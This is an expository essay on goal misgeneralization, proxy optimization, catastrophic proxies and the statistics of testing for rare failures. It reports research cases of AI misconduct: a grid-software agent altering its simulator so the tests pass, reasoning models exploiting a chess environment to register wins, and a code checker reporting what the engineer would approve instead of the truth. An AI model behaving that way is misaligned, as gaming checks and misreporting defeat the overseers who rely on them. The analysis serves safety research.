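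A little variety in training is not always enough. In Langosco and colleagues' maze experiment, the cheese was in the upper right corner during training, and the mouse still ran to that corner when they moved the cheese. They then varied the cheese's position in training within a region around the corner, and the mouse kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. A likely reason is that heading for the upper right still brought the mouse close to the cheese every time, whereas a randomly placed coin can be anywhere in the level. Variety helps when it includes situations in which the proxy does badly, and designers have to know or guess what the proxy is to be sure of including them. Minimax regret training tries to find such situations automatically.

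Goal misgeneralization can occur outside games and without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model, a prompt containing ten example conversations about simple sums such as *x* + *y* − 3. Each example had exactly two unknown variables, and the computer asked for their values before giving the answer. Gopher handled new sums with one or three unknowns well. But when the sum was 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering 8, although the instructions in the prompt were to give the value once all the variables were known. It behaved as though its goal was to ask at least one question before answering.

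Gopher could obviously do the sum. This matters because Shah's team calls a failure goal misgeneralization only if a better prompt or a little extra training would bring out the abilities the intended goal requires in the new situation.

### When training can't rule out the wrong goal

Friedl and colleagues turn the mouse's predicament into a general result. Let $R$ be the goal that the training reward expresses, $\tilde R$ some other goal, and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of distributions that developers can use for training, which is usually much smaller than the set $\mathcal{L}$ that the requirement covers. The training environment has *goal-environment ambiguity* between the two goals if the same policies are optimal for both under every training distribution:

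$$\arg\max_{\pi}V^{R}(\pi;\Lambda)=\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\Lambda)\quad\text{for every }\Lambda\in\mathcal{S}.$$

A goal $\tilde R$ diverges substantially from $R$ if, under some distribution, every optimal policy for $\tilde R$ performs very badly on $R$. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it is optimal for $R$ under all the training distributions but, under new ones, is optimal for some other goal and performs very badly on $R$.

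Their Lemma 1 concerns a training method that may output any agent that is optimal in training. They prove that this method may output an agent that misgeneralizes its goal if the environment is ambiguous between $R$ and a substantially divergent $\tilde R$. The proof uses an agent that is optimal for $\tilde R$ everywhere. Because the environment is ambiguous, this agent is also optimal for $R$ under every training distribution, so training may output it. But it does very badly by $R$ under some new distribution, because $\tilde R$ diverges substantially from $R$.

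The proof is short because its assumptions already contain most of the conclusion, especially the assumption that training is indifferent between equally capable agents. By "indifferent", the paper means that, as far as developers can tell, the algorithm might output either agent. So the lemma's "may" means that developers can't rule out a bad outcome. It doesn't mean that the bad outcome is likely or that training picks at random.

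The lemma is useful mainly because it shows what developers would have to change. They can remove the ambiguity by adding training situations that distinguish the intended goal from the alternatives, as with the 2 percent of CoinRun levels. Or they can remove the indifference by finding a training method that they have reason to believe favors the intended goal.

Armstrong and colleagues removed the ambiguity after the original training. Their agent explored 50 of the new CoinRun levels without receiving reward and formed two hypotheses about what the reward was for. It then showed a person a typical image of success under each hypothesis, and the person's choice guided further training. The resulting agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of test levels. Another version, which pursued the average of the two hypotheses without asking anyone, got it in 65.42 percent. The method is proprietary,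 so outsiders can't easily check how far it extends. It also needs to see the new levels before it has to perform well in them, which isn't possible for a state nobody has foreseen.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal when its training rewards distinguish that goal from the intended one. In a grid game that Shah and colleagues designed, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster hits it. Shields protect it from monsters but earn nothing. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters are almost always around, and tested it on 200-step episodes. In the longer episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters but then went on collecting shields at the expense of apples. Its training had rewarded apples and never shields, which was enough information to tell the goals apart, but the difference between them had too little effect on the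 training score. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

### The code checker

More variety is harder to provide when people can't judge the situations that would distinguish one learned goal from another. Friedl's team describes an AI that learns to label pieces of code as correct or incorrect from labels supplied by a human engineer. Suppose every label in training is right. The AI might learn to report whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say, and both policies are optimal in training. They give different labels when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. An AI that has learned to report the engineer's opinion will call that code correct, even if it has detected the bug.

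Adding such code to the training set with the engineer's labels would make things worse, because those labels would be wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the environment, if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, every agent that is optimal by the training reward predicts the evaluator instead of reporting what it believes. Random mistakes don't have this effect because the AI can't predict them. But if the engineer consistently overlooks a certain kind of memory error, the AI loses reward each time it reports one. With perfect labels, the result is weaker. If the evaluator would make mistakes under some distribution outside training, a training method that doesn't favor some capable agents over others may still produce one that predicts the evaluator.

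Planting bugs is a partial way around this. An engineer who plants a subtle bug in working code can label the code correctly without having to find the bug. Planted bugs serve as distinguishing situations because an AI that predicts the opinion of someone who only reads the code will do badly on them. This works to the extent that planted bugs resemble the ones nobody would think of planting. Friedl's team accepts that better tools can reveal hidden facts, but thinks it unlikely that developers will ever be able to observe every fact they want to ask about.

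### Predicting an agent from its behavior

Even if developers knew an agent's exact goal, they might not be able to predict what it would do in a new situation, because that also depends on its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an observer can infer from behavior alone. They generously assume that the observer knows the goal, that the agent always takes the action it expects to serve this goal best, and that the agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions in the training environment are exactly right.

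The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. A patient's blood pressure, recorded as 0 or 1, also affects the outcome. There are five equally common types of patient, and the type is hidden. In training, treatment 0 works for 40 percent of patients and treatment 1 for 60 percent. A hospital wants to use the AI for patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure reading at 1. The table lists what happens to each type in training, and what would happen with the reading fixed at 1 under two causal models. In each pair of answers, the first is whether treatment 0 works and the second is whether treatment 1 works.

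| Patient type | Reading in training | Outcomes in training | Reading fixed at 1, model A | Reading fixed at 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no, yes | no, yes | no, yes |
| 2 | 0 | no, yes | no, no | yes, no |
| 3 | 0 | yes, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| 4 | 1 | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes |
| 5 | 0 | no, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| Success rate | | 40%, 60% | 20%, 80% | 80%, 40% |

Both models fit the training data perfectly. An AI that has learned model A will give the new patients treatment 1, and an AI that has learned model B will give them treatment 0. The models agree about types 1 and 4, whose reading was already 1. They disagree about types 2, 3 and 5 because nobody has seen these patients with a reading of 1.

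An observer can rule out a decision only if some alternative beats it in every model that fits the data. In the example, patients who had a reading of 1 and recovered on treatment 1 make up 40 percent of the total. In the least favorable model, treatment 1 would help nobody else, so its success rate with the new patients is at least 40 percent. For treatment 0, the corresponding share is 20 percent. In the most favorable model, treatment 0 would also help all 60 percent whose reading was 0, for a success rate of 80 percent. The observer can't rule out treatment 0, because it could do better than treatment 1. The observer can't rule out treatment 1 either, because it might succeed every time, while treatment 0 is only guaranteed to succeed at least 20 percent of the time.

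The same reasoning gives a general condition, which is simplest when the agent has no other information about the case. Write $z$ for the new fixed value and $P(z)$ for the share of training cases that already had it, whichever decision the agent took. An observer can rule out decision $d^*$ if and only if some other decision $d$ satisfies

$$P_d(z,\text{success})>P_{d^*}(z,\text{success})+1-P(z).$$

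The term $1-P(z)$ is the share of training cases that give no information about the new situation, and the observer must allow that all of them might favor $d^*$. If $z$ was rare in training, this term is close to 1 and the left side is close to 0, so the observer cannot rule anything out.

In fact $z$ has to be quite common. Suppose that, among training cases with the value $z$, decision $d$ succeeds in a fraction $a$ and $d^*$ in a fraction $b$. Then the condition becomes

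$$P(z)>\frac{1}{1+a-b}.$$

Even if $d$ always succeeded in those cases and $d^*$ always failed, $z$ would have to occur in more than half of all training cases. For the medical AI, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.5, so a reading of 1 would have to occur in more than two thirds of cases, but it occurs in 40 percent. Testing a system mostly on ordinary cases therefore gives an observer very little evidence about how it will behave in a situation that was unusual in training.

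If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, nothing the AI does in training rules out any decision. Uncertainty about the AI's goal also loosens the bounds. Bellot and colleagues consider an AI that pursues its own notion of health, which matches the real measure at least 90 percent of the time when the patient is well by that measure. In the original example, the observer knew that the AI would expect treatment 1 to do at most 0.4 worse than treatment 0. With the AI's own notion of health, this limit rises to 0.64. If the observer doesn't know how that notion relates to the real measure, the limit rises to 1, so the AI's behavior gives no information.

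These bounds allow for every causal model that fits the data, however contrived, and use only the agent's behavior. Observers can tighten them if they have watched the agent in several environments or know something about the causal structure of the problem. Very high capability would also help, because Richens and Everitt showed that an agent that does well under every shift must have learned a close approximation to the true causal model, so it couldn't hold both model A and model B. However, their result takes the agent's goal as given, and an agent that understands the world perfectly can still have the wrong goal.

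### Which goals does training favor?

The main objection to these results is that they show such failures are possible without showing that they are likely. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this about their own examples, many of which they designed to display the failure. They also expect that real training will usually make one of the competing goals much more likely than the other because of *inductive bias*, the tendency of a model and its training method to favor some solutions that fit the data over others.

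In CoinRun, training consistently favored the right-hand end over the coin. If the outcome had been random, some of the ten runs should have produced agents that sought the coin, but none did. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time, so it had generalized by color more than by shape, although nothing in the reward favored color or shape. A bias this consistent is useful in one way, because researchers could learn to predict it, but in CoinRun it favored the wrong goal.

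Langosco's team gives two reasons to expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal. The proxy may depend on simpler features, and it may come up more often, giving the agent more frequent signs of progress. In a game where agents collect keys to open chests, the team rewarded an agent only for opening chests. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys were plentiful and chests scarce, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though it could use only half of them. Arghal and colleagues found a similar tendency in a language model agent without this kind of training. In a maze with a useless key on one of two paths, the agent picked up the key 67.3 percent of the time.

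Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5 percent in 2023, expects training to favor much better goals than this. He was answering Yudkowsky, who often compares training to evolution, a comparison Pope thinks is misleading. Natural selection favored people who left many descendants, but people came to care about things like sex and rich food, and then invented contraception. Pope points out that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't make them care about it. But an AI trained on human writing picks up a detailed understanding of what people value, and training can build on that. Evolution also couldn't discourage a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed, whereas developers who see an AI doing something bad can penalize that behavior directly.

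Pope also objects to reasoning from the vast range of possible minds. Real systems come from similar training methods and learn from data that people produced, so he expects them to fall within a small part of that range, fairly close to humans. He thinks human values form through a fairly simple learning process, not very different from the one used to train current AI, and that researchers could guide a similar process in machines.

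*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, a 2024 report by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes the opposite view. It argues that training on behavior leaves many aspects of a system's goals undetermined, so the system will probably pursue something its designers didn't intend. This resembles the counting argument that many goals fit the training behavior but only a few of them are acceptable. The report adds that an AI capable of major new science would have to learn new facts and skills as it worked, which would keep taking it into unfamiliar situations. The researchers claim that current methods are unlikely to produce a well-aligned system, but not that such a system is impossible.

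Counting the goals that fit the training data is a poor way to predict which one training will produce. An endless number of goals fit the CoinRun levels, including absurd ones such as going right on weekdays and left on Sundays, but none of the ten runs produced anything like that. Pope is right that predictions have to consider the biases of the training method actually used. But his argument needs more than a bias toward sensible, human-like goals, because "report whether the code is correct" and "report what the engineer would say" are both sensible, and an AI trained on human writing will have both concepts. Understanding people better makes it easier for an AI to do what they want, but also to predict what they will approve of. Penalizing bad behavior works when people recognize it and can still respond, so it does not address undetected bugs or irreversible catastrophes.

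*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a language model trained on multiple-choice questions for which the right answer was always option A. The training data contained no false statements and every reward was correct, but the model learned to choose answers by position rather than content, and its written reasoning no longer matched the option it chose. A language model already has some idea of what a correct answer is before this kind of training begins, so training favored the simpler proxy even though the right concept was available. This weakens the claim that understanding protects a system from bad proxies. However, the setup is artificial, with a pattern as perfect as the one in CoinRun, and the result doesn't show how often ordinary training contains a pattern this strong.

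Shah and colleagues describe one failure from an experiment that wasn't designed to produce it. Other researchers had trained an agent to visit colored spheres in the right order, often alongside an expert bot that knew the order. The agent learned to follow the bot. When its partner was a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent still followed and did far worse than it would have by moving at random, even though it could observe its own negative rewards the whole time.

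Shah's team suggests measuring how common such failures are by varying, one at a time, features that never changed during training and counting how many changes make a system pursue the wrong goal. Any real training distribution has many fixed features, such as the absence of a major world war or the low price of clean water in rich countries. Suppose there are 1,000 of them and changing only 1 percent makes the system pursue the wrong goal. Training would then have favored the intended goal 99 percent of the time, which would support optimism about ordinary use. But the system would still competently pursue the wrong goal after any of those ten changes, and even one such change would violate a requirement that it pursue the intended goal in every state of the world.

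## How optimization leads to the rare states where goals disagree

A proxy goal that goes wrong in only one situation in a million can still be unsafe if a capable agent pursues it. That frequency holds under a particular distribution of situations, and the agent can change the distribution. If the goal gives the rare situation a high value, the agent has a reason to bring it about.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the code keeps passing. Outages become less frequent, but a catastrophic blackout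 is now a serious risk. An agent that acted at random would be much safer, because it would hardly ever write a change that the company's engineers accepted.

In machine learning, *performativity* is a system's influence on the data it will later encounter. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) repeats the standard example of a recommendation system whose suggestions gradually change how its users behave. The effect is stronger the more a system can transform its surroundings. Because the deployment distribution then depends on the policy, developers can't estimate it before choosing a policy. A worst-case requirement still applies, provided that the set $\mathcal{L}$ includes every distribution the agent could create.

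### More options, more problems

A stronger agent can also choose from more plans. Let $\Pi_1$ be the policies that an agent can find and carry out today, and $\Pi_2$ the larger set that it will have once it is more capable. From each set, the agent picks the policy that does best by its own goal $\tilde R$. Call these choices $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and let $v_0$ be the value, by the intended goal $R$, of never running the agent. Some writers on AI safety use the phrase "more options, more problems" for the case in which

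$$V^{R}(\pi_1)>v_0>V^{R}(\pi_2).$$

The agent benefits people while its options are narrow but leaves them worse off than they would be without it once its options widen, even though its goal and its way of choosing stay the same. Suppose an AI's goal is to produce as many smiles as possible. While it can only talk to people and help them, it produces the most smiles by making people happy. If it later learns to build things molecule by molecule, it can produce far more by filling the world with microscopic smiling faces.

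The second plan is bizarre because of *edge instantiation*, the tendency of the best solution by some measure to lie at an extreme of what is possible. Happy people still count as a source of smiles, but each one takes more space and resources than a tiny face. Developers who foresee a bad plan can forbid it, but the agent will then move to whichever remaining plan scores highest. Marklund and colleagues point out that developers can usually patch a reward against any failure they have identified, so no single bad outcome is inevitable. However, there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

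Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Goodhart's curse* is a statistical version of this. An agent that searches for the plan with the highest proxy score also selects for plans whose scores are too high. Suppose a proxy scores almost every plan correctly, between 0 and 10, but one plan in a million is worthless and mistakenly gets a score of 100. An agent that considers 100 plans has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding such a plan. With a million plans the chance is 63 percent, and with 100 million it is practically certain. Although the proxy is equally accurate in all three cases, an agent that almost always chooses a good plan when it considers 100 will almost always choose a worthless one when it considers 100 million.

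Current systems sometimes turn to an unintended option only when the intended one fails. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers told reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to win against a chess engine. Once the models inferred that they couldn't beat the engine by legal play, they often exploited flaws in the chess environment to register a win.

### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

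In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy goal includes only some of them. The person prefers more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can increase one attribute only by decreasing another. Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute has its lowest possible value there. Otherwise, the robot could reduce an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase one in the proxy, which would raise its score.

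Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising income, the quality of users' engagement, content variety, and community well-being, but they reward the system only for the first two. Income is easy to measure, engagement quality and variety take more effort and money to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. Total value is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100.

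Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the site starts with 3 for income, 3 for engagement, and 6 each for variety and well-being, a total of 18. The system might first move all four to 5, which raises the total to 20, the highest possible. But its proxy score is then only 10 and can still rise, so the system continues until income and engagement are at about 7.1 each and variety and well-being are at zero, a total of 14.1. Someone who watched only the first stage would have seen the proxy and the true value rise together.

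A second theorem gives conditions under which the damage has no limit. Optimizing the proxy eventually takes true value below any given level, as long as some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy if and only if the setting meets a condition called compactness. Roughly, this means that no attribute can rise or fall forever while the state stays feasible and its true value stays above a given level.

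In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) accepts the first theorem but thinks compactness is the wrong condition. Neth gives an example in which people care about happiness and beauty equally, but an agent maximizes only happiness and ends with 4.25 units of it and no beauty. That outcome is worse than starting with 3 units of each, a total of 6, but slightly better than starting with 2 of each, a total of 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't distinguish harm from improvement. People avoid harm in the second case because beauty can't fall below zero. Compactness also excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although proxies can clearly do harm under those functions too.

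Neth proposes two conditions instead. *Minimal balance* holds if every best possible state has more than the minimum of at least one attribute that the proxy leaves out. Optimizing the proxy then never reaches a best state. *Actual balance*, a stronger condition, holds if the present state has more than the minimum of some omitted attribute, and every state with the minimum of that attribute is worse than the present one. Optimizing the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. A present state with 3 units each of happiness and beauty meets this condition, but one with 2 units of each doesn't.

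This account seems better because we can check its condition by asking whether losing a given thing would make the world worse than it is now, whatever else we got in exchange. For many things, it surely would. Neth admits that the results concern only the long run and don't show how long a proxy stays useful. They also cover only part of what can go wrong, since a proxy might include everything that matters and still weigh it wrongly.

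### One wrong state at a railway junction

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) give the most general results of this kind in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They imagine researchers who train an agent, check that its values are close to human values, and then let it optimize the world. The value that people place on a world state $x$ is $f(x)$, and the value that the agent places on it is $g(x)$. Here $x$ is a state the agent brings about, rather than the circumstances it starts from.

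An *optimizer*, in their definition, takes the agent's values, an initial distribution over states and a number $k\ge 0$, the agent's *optimizing power*, and returns a new distribution. With zero power, the distribution stays as it was. More power never lowers the expected value of $g$. As power grows without limit, practically all the probability moves to states whose value is as close as one likes to the highest that $g$ allows. The definition covers many ways of optimizing. One of them is the Boltzmann optimizer, which for a finite number of states gives state $x$ the probability

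$$\Omega_k(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{k g(x)}}{\sum_y p(y)\,e^{k g(y)}},$$

where $p$ is the initial distribution.

The agent's goal $g$ is a *catastrophic proxy* if, from every initial distribution and for every optimizer, the expected value of $f$ falls to its minimum as power grows. A goal that ruins the world under some optimizers but not others therefore doesn't count.

In the paper's main example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction where two trains are arriving. People assign a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight on, 0.7 to only the second turning, 0.4 to only the first turning, and 0 to both turning, which makes them crash. The agent agrees with people about the first three states but assigns the crash a value of 1.0.

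Suppose all four states are equally likely at first and the agent is a Boltzmann optimizer. The table shows the probability of a crash under this agent and the expected value to people. The last column shows what an equally powerful agent with the intended goal would achieve.

| Optimizing power | Chance of a crash | Expected human value | Expected human value with the intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
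| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 99.3% | 0.006 | 0.90 |

At power 1, the mistake has little effect. The agent makes the crash slightly more likely, but it also shifts probability from the worse detour to the straight route, which nearly makes up for the added risk. At power 50, it shifts almost all the probability from the other three states to the crash.

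A crash with a starting probability of 25 percent is not rare, so suppose instead that it starts at one in a million and the other three states share the rest equally. Expected human value then starts at 0.67 and rises to 0.90 at power 50, where the chance of a crash is still only 0.04 percent. That chance reaches 6 percent at power 100 and 91 percent at power 150, where expected human value has fallen to 0.08. Making the crash ten times rarer at the start would delay this drop by only about 23 units of power, because the odds of a crash grow exponentially with power.

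The general theorem behind the example concerns any finite set of states with values between 0 and 1. The researchers' check guarantees that the agent's values differ from human values in at most a fraction $\beta$ of the states. If people don't value all states equally, and no state has the perfect value of 1, then a catastrophic proxy can pass the check exactly when

$$\beta\ge\frac{1}{|X|},$$

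where $|X|$ is the number of states. In other words, it can pass as soon as the check allows a single mistake. The proof takes the state that people like least and changes its value to 1. The new goal has this state as its only favorite, so every optimizer ends up there.

A check that allows one wrong state in four is obviously lax for the junction. But with 30 switches there are more than a billion configurations, and the check would have to be correct for every one.

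The result is milder if people consider some states perfect. Provided that they assign at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy can pass only if the check allows more mistakes than there are perfect states. The agent has to undervalue every perfect state and overvalue a terrible one, because otherwise an optimizer could choose a perfect state. If 1,000 of a million states are perfect, a catastrophic proxy requires at least 1,001 mistakes.

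This is less reassuring than it sounds because the definition of a catastrophic goal is demanding. If the straight route at the junction were worth a perfect 1.0 and the agent wrongly gave the crash 1.0 too, the goal wouldn't count as catastrophic. But a very powerful Boltzmann optimizer that began with equal probabilities would still cause a crash half the time. The important difference between the two theorems seems to be whether the scale allows a bad state to score higher than the best one, which is always possible when a proxy has no maximum score.

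### A spike too thin to find

Real worlds don't come as a short list of states. Cross and colleagues therefore also consider a world described by $n$ numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Human values and the agent's values are both continuous and range from exactly 0 to exactly 1. The researchers draw sample states from a distribution of their choice, and their check guarantees that

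$$\Pr\big[\,|g(x)-f(x)|>\alpha\,\big]<\beta.$$

The agent's values are within $\alpha$ of human values except in a small proportion $\beta$ of cases. The theorem is that a catastrophic proxy can pass this check for every possible $f$, however small $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are, as long as they aren't zero.

The proof builds such an agent by starting with a copy of human values and trimming the extremes slightly, so that no state scores close to 1. Then it picks a state $b$ that people value at 0 and adds a narrow spike there that rises to 1. A second spike goes down to 0 somewhere else, so that the agent's values cover the full range. The trimming changes values by less than $\alpha$, and the spikes can be narrow enough that random samples almost never land in them. But $b$ is now the agent's favorite state by a clear margin, so enough optimizing power will always take the world there.

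The theorem requires the samples to be spread out. If the researchers knew the worst state and always tested it, no proxy could drive human value all the way to 0, though a proxy with a spike right beside that state could still bring human value arbitrarily close to 0.

Cross and colleagues say that such a proxy isn't very natural, and they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if the check is strict. But the word "thin" makes the spike sound more contrived than it has to be. In a ten-dimensional world, a ball whose radius is a tenth of the box's width fills less than a billionth of the box's volume. A region like that could contain many similar states that share some unusual feature, and uniform sampling would almost never find it.

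The team's informal account of the paper, *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, mentions that a hidden spike could be ruled out by checking that the agent's values are within $\alpha$ of human values in every state. The agent's favorite state would then be at most $2\alpha$ worse, by human values, than the best state, because the agent could overrate its favorite by at most $\alpha$ and underrate the best state by at most $\alpha$. This check applies the same demand for robustness in every state to the agent's values. The team doubts that anyone could guarantee that the values stay this close, since one small local change in either set is enough to break the bound.

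### Caring about everything, in the wrong proportions

In the third model, Cross's team assumes that training has made the agent care about everything people care about, which one might hope would prevent these failures. Human value and the agent's value depend on the same attributes and rise with each of them. People and the agent can differ only in how much of one attribute they would give up for another.

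An agent like this ends up in a state where no attribute could increase without another decreasing. Economists call the set of such states the Pareto frontier. The theorem shows that when the possible states are limited, every point on the frontier maximizes some proxy that increases with every attribute. Optimizing the worst such proxy therefore reduces human value to the lowest level found on the frontier.

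The paper's example is an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Cheaper ingredients allow more meals but make customers less satisfied. Suppose the squares of the two attributes can add up to at most 100, and people value satisfaction twice as much as meals. The best weighted total is then 22.4, with about 4.5 for meals and 8.9 for satisfaction. An agent that instead gives meals double weight reverses those two figures, and people get 17.9. An agent with the worst proxy serves as many meals as possible and lets satisfaction fall to zero, which leaves people with 10.

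People lose more than half of what they could have had, but the agent won't close the restaurant, which would be worth 0. A complete catastrophe is possible only if the range of possible states has an unusual shape, in which some state neither beats nor loses to any other state on every attribute at once. An agent that knows everything that matters to people will therefore avoid the very worst outcome in most cases. This protects people less if parts of the frontier are very bad, which might be true for a superintelligence because it has many more ways to trade one good thing for another.

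### How likely are such proxies?

Cross's theorems all prove that certain goals exist and would pass a check, but they don't give the probability that training would produce one. Training favors some goals over others, as CoinRun showed, and a bias toward simplicity might make a goal with an isolated spike very unlikely. Cross and colleagues considered assuming such a bias, but a goal is simple or complicated only relative to a programming language, and the choice of language can make the probability of catastrophe arbitrarily high or low. A real estimate would require finding out what counts as simple for an actual training method.

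A sceptic can also point out that most errors in an agent's values are harmless. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives the example of a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. This system is misaligned in a loose sense, but an argument for catastrophe requires a system that wants something enough to outweigh the disempowerment of humanity. The $2\alpha$ bound supports the sceptic. An agent whose values are only slightly wrong in every state loses only a little, however powerful it is, because the largest error among the states it can reach limits the loss.

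Still, an error that looks small can do great harm, even without a spike. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent with a real goal worth a large reward $M$ and an intermediate step that is only useful for reaching that goal. The proxy mistakenly gives a reward of $M/20$ for being at the intermediate step. An agent that reaches the goal collects $M$ but then takes a very long time to get back. If each round takes 100 steps, pursuing the goal earns about $M/100$ per step, while staying at the intermediate step earns $M/20$ per step. So the agent stays there and never reaches the goal. The mistaken reward is small compared with the reward for success, but it is five times the average reward per step from pursuing the goal. This mistake is easy to make because people often reward progress. The agent that hoarded keys instead of opening chests had learned something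 similar, even though no one had rewarded it for collecting keys.

Marklund and colleagues go further and try to show that a safe goal is hard to specify, rather than merely that an unsafe one exists. They ask how much information about human values a proxy must contain for a very capable agent to pursue it safely. In their simplest model, a random outcome is safe with probability $q$, a capable agent has a chance $p$ of being able to bring about any given outcome, and the designers want the result to be safe with probability at least $v$, where $v$ is larger than $q$. The proxy must then contain at least

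$$\frac{1}{p}\left(v\log_2\frac{v}{q}+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-q}\right)$$

bits of information about what people value. The part in brackets is roughly the cost of pointing out a safe outcome. The factor $1/p$ is there because that outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the designers need a long list of alternatives.

They estimate that for the coding agent, one outcome could take terabytes to describe and the list might have millions or billions of entries, which would be infeasible. But the amount of data needed depends heavily on $q$. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, $p$ is one in a billion, and the designers want even odds of safety, the formula gives about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which is a lot of human judgment to collect but not an impossible amount.

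The proof also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Human values aren't like that, since someone who dreads one blackout will dread nearly all of them. Marklund's team extends the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same value, and argues that the list of alternatives would stay about as long. Even then, the agent can't use what it knows about one group to learn about another. So the result is a strong argument against trying to specify outcomes one at a time, and a weaker one against an agent that learns general principles.

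Drawing on recent mathematical work on Goodhart's law, Maier and colleagues compare how often a proxy is wrong by an extreme amount with how often the true goal takes extreme values. If extreme errors are rarer, a very high proxy score usually indicates a truly good outcome, and more optimization keeps helping. As extreme errors become more common, optimization first stops helping and then does harm, in some cases without limit. Mathematicians have proved this only for particular families of distributions.

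Maier's team thinks the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a proxy for complex human preferences leaves many things unconstrained. Their argument is weaker here, because they also say that nobody can write down the true goal and so nobody can measure the proxy's errors. Without that measurement, they can't rule out the reassuring case. The inability to measure errors does support their other claim, that developers can't tell in advance how much optimization is too much.

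They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization, with a safety margin. Cross and colleagues similarly recommend designs that optimize less, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the better actions instead of always taking the best. Marklund's team proves that, under mild conditions, some proxy optimized to a limited degree does better than an uninformed policy, but the theorem doesn't give the stopping point. In the railway example with the rare crash, an operator running the agent at power 50 would see nearly ideal results and might reasonably decide to triple its power, which would make a crash almost certain.

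## What testing can show about rare states

Developers can guard against rare failures by running a system many times before release and counting how often it fails. If it never fails in these tests, the strength of that evidence depends on the number of tests and on where the test situations came from.

### Three divided by the number of tests

Suppose testers draw $n$ situations independently from some distribution, and the system fails in a fraction $p$ of situations under that distribution. The chance that every test comes out clean is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for $p$ gives

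$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a system's true failure rate were higher than $3/n$, it would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing all $n$ tests. So if it passes them all, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below $3/n$, but the tests alone don't justify a stronger claim.

Ten thousand clean tests put the bound at 0.03 percent. If people use the system a billion times a day, it could fail 300,000 times daily and still be consistent with the test results. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three billion clean tests, and even that rate is far too high if the failure is a catastrophe. The hypothetical system with one bad situation among 10,000 would pass 10,000 random tests about 37 percent of the time.

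Aircraft software engineers found decades ago that very rare failures can take too long to measure by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) considered a system that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the system would run for about ten billion hours between failures, so testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one fail.

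Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined a popular way around the problem, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system uses the majority's answer. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers may make the same mistakes, and showing that joint failures are that rare takes as much testing as showing that a single program fails that rarely. The same objection applies to an AI developer who multiplies the error rates of several monitors.

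In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that if a program has run for $t$ hours without failing, someone with no prior knowledge of it should give it an even chance of running for another $t$ hours without failing. To expect a billion hours without failure, an engineer therefore needs a billion hours of failure-free testing or other very good reasons for confidence.

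Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In a command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini discuss, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70.

### Making rare failures common

Testers can get below $3/n$ if they learn more from each test than whether the system passed. One way is *importance sampling*, in which they draw samples from a source that produces failures often and then correct for having done so. If $P$ is the original source and $Q$ the altered one, the failure rate under $P$ is

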